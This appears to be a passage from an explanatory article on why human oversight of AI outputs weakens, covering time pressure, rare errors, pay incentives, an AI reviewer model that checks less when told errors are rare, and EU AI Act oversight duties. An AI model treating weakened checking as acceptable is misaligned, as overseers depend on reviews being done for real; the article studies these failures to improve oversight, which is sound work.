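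The setting made it unusually hard to resist bad advice. The researchers chose difficult questions with two possible answers, and people in an earlier test got only 47% right, about the same as guessing. Those in the first experiment were undergraduates. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up, whereas a lawyer can open a cited case. But many professionals do have to wait for feedback. The clinicians who predicted cerebral palsy might not learn for a year or more whether the AI was right, and a consultant may never learn how another brand would have worked out for the client.

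### Time pressure

In Lee and colleagues' survey, 44 participants (14%) mentioned lack of time. One sales representative had little time to "ponder over the result" because they used AI to meet a daily quota and feared losing their job if they missed it. If an employer raises the quota because AI saves time, the time saved can disappear.

A reviewer who has 60 minutes for 20 reports can spend three minutes on each. If AI doubles the number of reports, they have 90 seconds for each. The reviewer may still intend to open every source, but if that takes two minutes per report, they can do so for at most 30 of the 40 reports and must leave the other 10 unread.

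People in the survey blame time pressure, but the survey doesn't measure how many errors that pressure causes. The BCG experiment doesn't measure this either. Consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner and made more mistakes, but the experiment didn't randomly give them less time. A direct test would assign reviewers different deadlines for the same outputs and count the errors they miss.

### When errors become rare

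If only one output in 50 is wrong, most checks find no error, and each of those checks gives the reviewer another reason to expect the next output to be fine. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that failures are a normal part of how agents work but become harder to notice as the system becomes more seamless.

A better model can still reduce the number of errors that get through, even if people check its work less carefully. Consider 1,000 outputs:

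| AI error rate | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| 2% | 40% | 8 | 12 |
| 2% | 0% | 0 | 20 |

In this example, a reviewer could stop checking the better model and miss no more errors than before. But the comparison assumes that all errors do equal harm. If the better model has stopped making small mistakes but still makes a few disastrous ones, weaker checking could do more damage.

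Rare errors also make it expensive to pay for vigilance. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which the pay needed to ensure consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A simplified example shows why. Suppose an employer can't see whether a reviewer checks an output, and pays a fee F whenever no error comes to light afterwards. Let q be the AI's error rate, d the reviewer's detection rate and e the cost of the reviewer's effort. Checking increases the chance of receiving the fee by q × d, so it is worthwhile for the reviewer only if

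F ≥ e / (q × d)

If the effort of checking is worth €1 and the detection rate is 80%, the fee must be at least €12.50 when 10% of outputs are wrong and at least €62.50 when 2% are. The employer has to pay it for nearly every output, including those the reviewer never opened. A company may then rationally delay better AI, accept occasional failures or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, according to Wharton. In practice, professional pride and any way of observing the check itself make the problem less severe.

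Experiments support parts of this account. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often a target appeared among the cases people labelled. As targets became rarer, people missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they wanted more evidence before reporting a target, not just that they saw less clearly. In one part of the study, people missed over half the targets when only 10% of cases contained one.

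Combining several people's answers did not help in that condition. If three reviewers each miss 60% of errors independently, a majority vote misses about 65%, because at least two must notice an error for the group to report it. An employer who wants a second reviewer to catch rare errors should therefore investigate an objection even if only one reviewer raises it, though this will also produce more false alarms.

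These participants were labelling cases, not checking an AI's work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI did both the writing and the reviewing. The reviewing model looked for errors in drafts based on companies' financial statements. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts were faulty. When the researchers told the model the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose. An AI reviewer can therefore also check less when errors are rare, without the boredom that might affect a person.

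An experiment by Dell'Acqua comes closer to professional practice. According to a description quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications with good AI, poor AI or none. Those with good AI reportedly became careless and made worse decisions than those with poor AI or none. This supports the idea that better tools can weaken human judgement. To isolate the effect of how rare errors are, researchers would need to show professionals the same errors among different numbers of correct AI outputs.

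### Commitments, pauses and training

People who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. The BCG consultants could have read the interviews and chosen a brand before opening the chat. The evidence that answering first improves results is mixed, since physicians in the trial on the order of opinions did not score significantly higher when they did so. It may still reveal disagreements worth checking, provided the AI doesn't see the person's answer and repeat it.

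Software can also force people to slow down. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others in which measures such as making people wait for the AI's output reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Miller writes, however, that such measures help only slightly and that the most demanding ones are the least popular.

A pause helps only if people use it to think. A doctor who has to wait 30 seconds for a suggested diagnosis might use the time to form her own or to answer a message. The same pause before each of 200 routine outputs a day would take 100 minutes, and people would probably just wait it out. Pauses make more sense before a few decisions that are hard to reverse. The success of Eleftheriou and colleagues' guided hints suggests that the kind of effort also matters.

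Training people to use AI may not teach them to check it. In the BCG experiment, consultants who received an overview of prompt writing were right about 11 percentage points less often than those who had only GPT-4. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that better prompting protects people from a wrong answer. Randazzo and colleagues recommend teaching employees to recognise persuasive tactics, but their study did not test such training.

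Feedback has better support. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people learned to distrust a bad assistant when they saw the correct answers. An employer could mix a few outputs with planted errors into a reviewer's work and reveal each error right after the reviewer has checked that output. The reviewer would encounter errors more often and learn which mistakes the tool tends to make, and the employer would see whether the reviewer was still checking. But a planted error could reach a client if nobody removed it, and reviewers might learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones.

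### Oversight as a job

Even a well-trained reviewer will struggle if the job is badly designed. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of experts in psychology or computer science checked an AI's grading of student answers. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they had learned about the AI's weaknesses to look for points it had awarded unfairly, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

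Participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI made decisions, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers. Faas and colleagues connected these wishes to a model of good work, in which a job should be stimulating, build mastery, allow autonomy, connect people with others and make tolerable demands. For the graders, this might mean fewer answers per session, the authority to change a mark and regular meetings to compare difficult cases. The workshops did not measure whether such changes help people catch more errors. Checking only borderline cases can also miss errors in confidently graded answers.

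Faas and colleagues also describe four conditions from earlier research for effective oversight. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. For example, a grader who notices an unfair mark may lack the power to change it, or may have that power but no longer care enough to use it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets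 a minimum detection rate or a minimum time for each decision.

The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring and grading, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, at the latest. The final dates depend on whether and in what form it is adopted.
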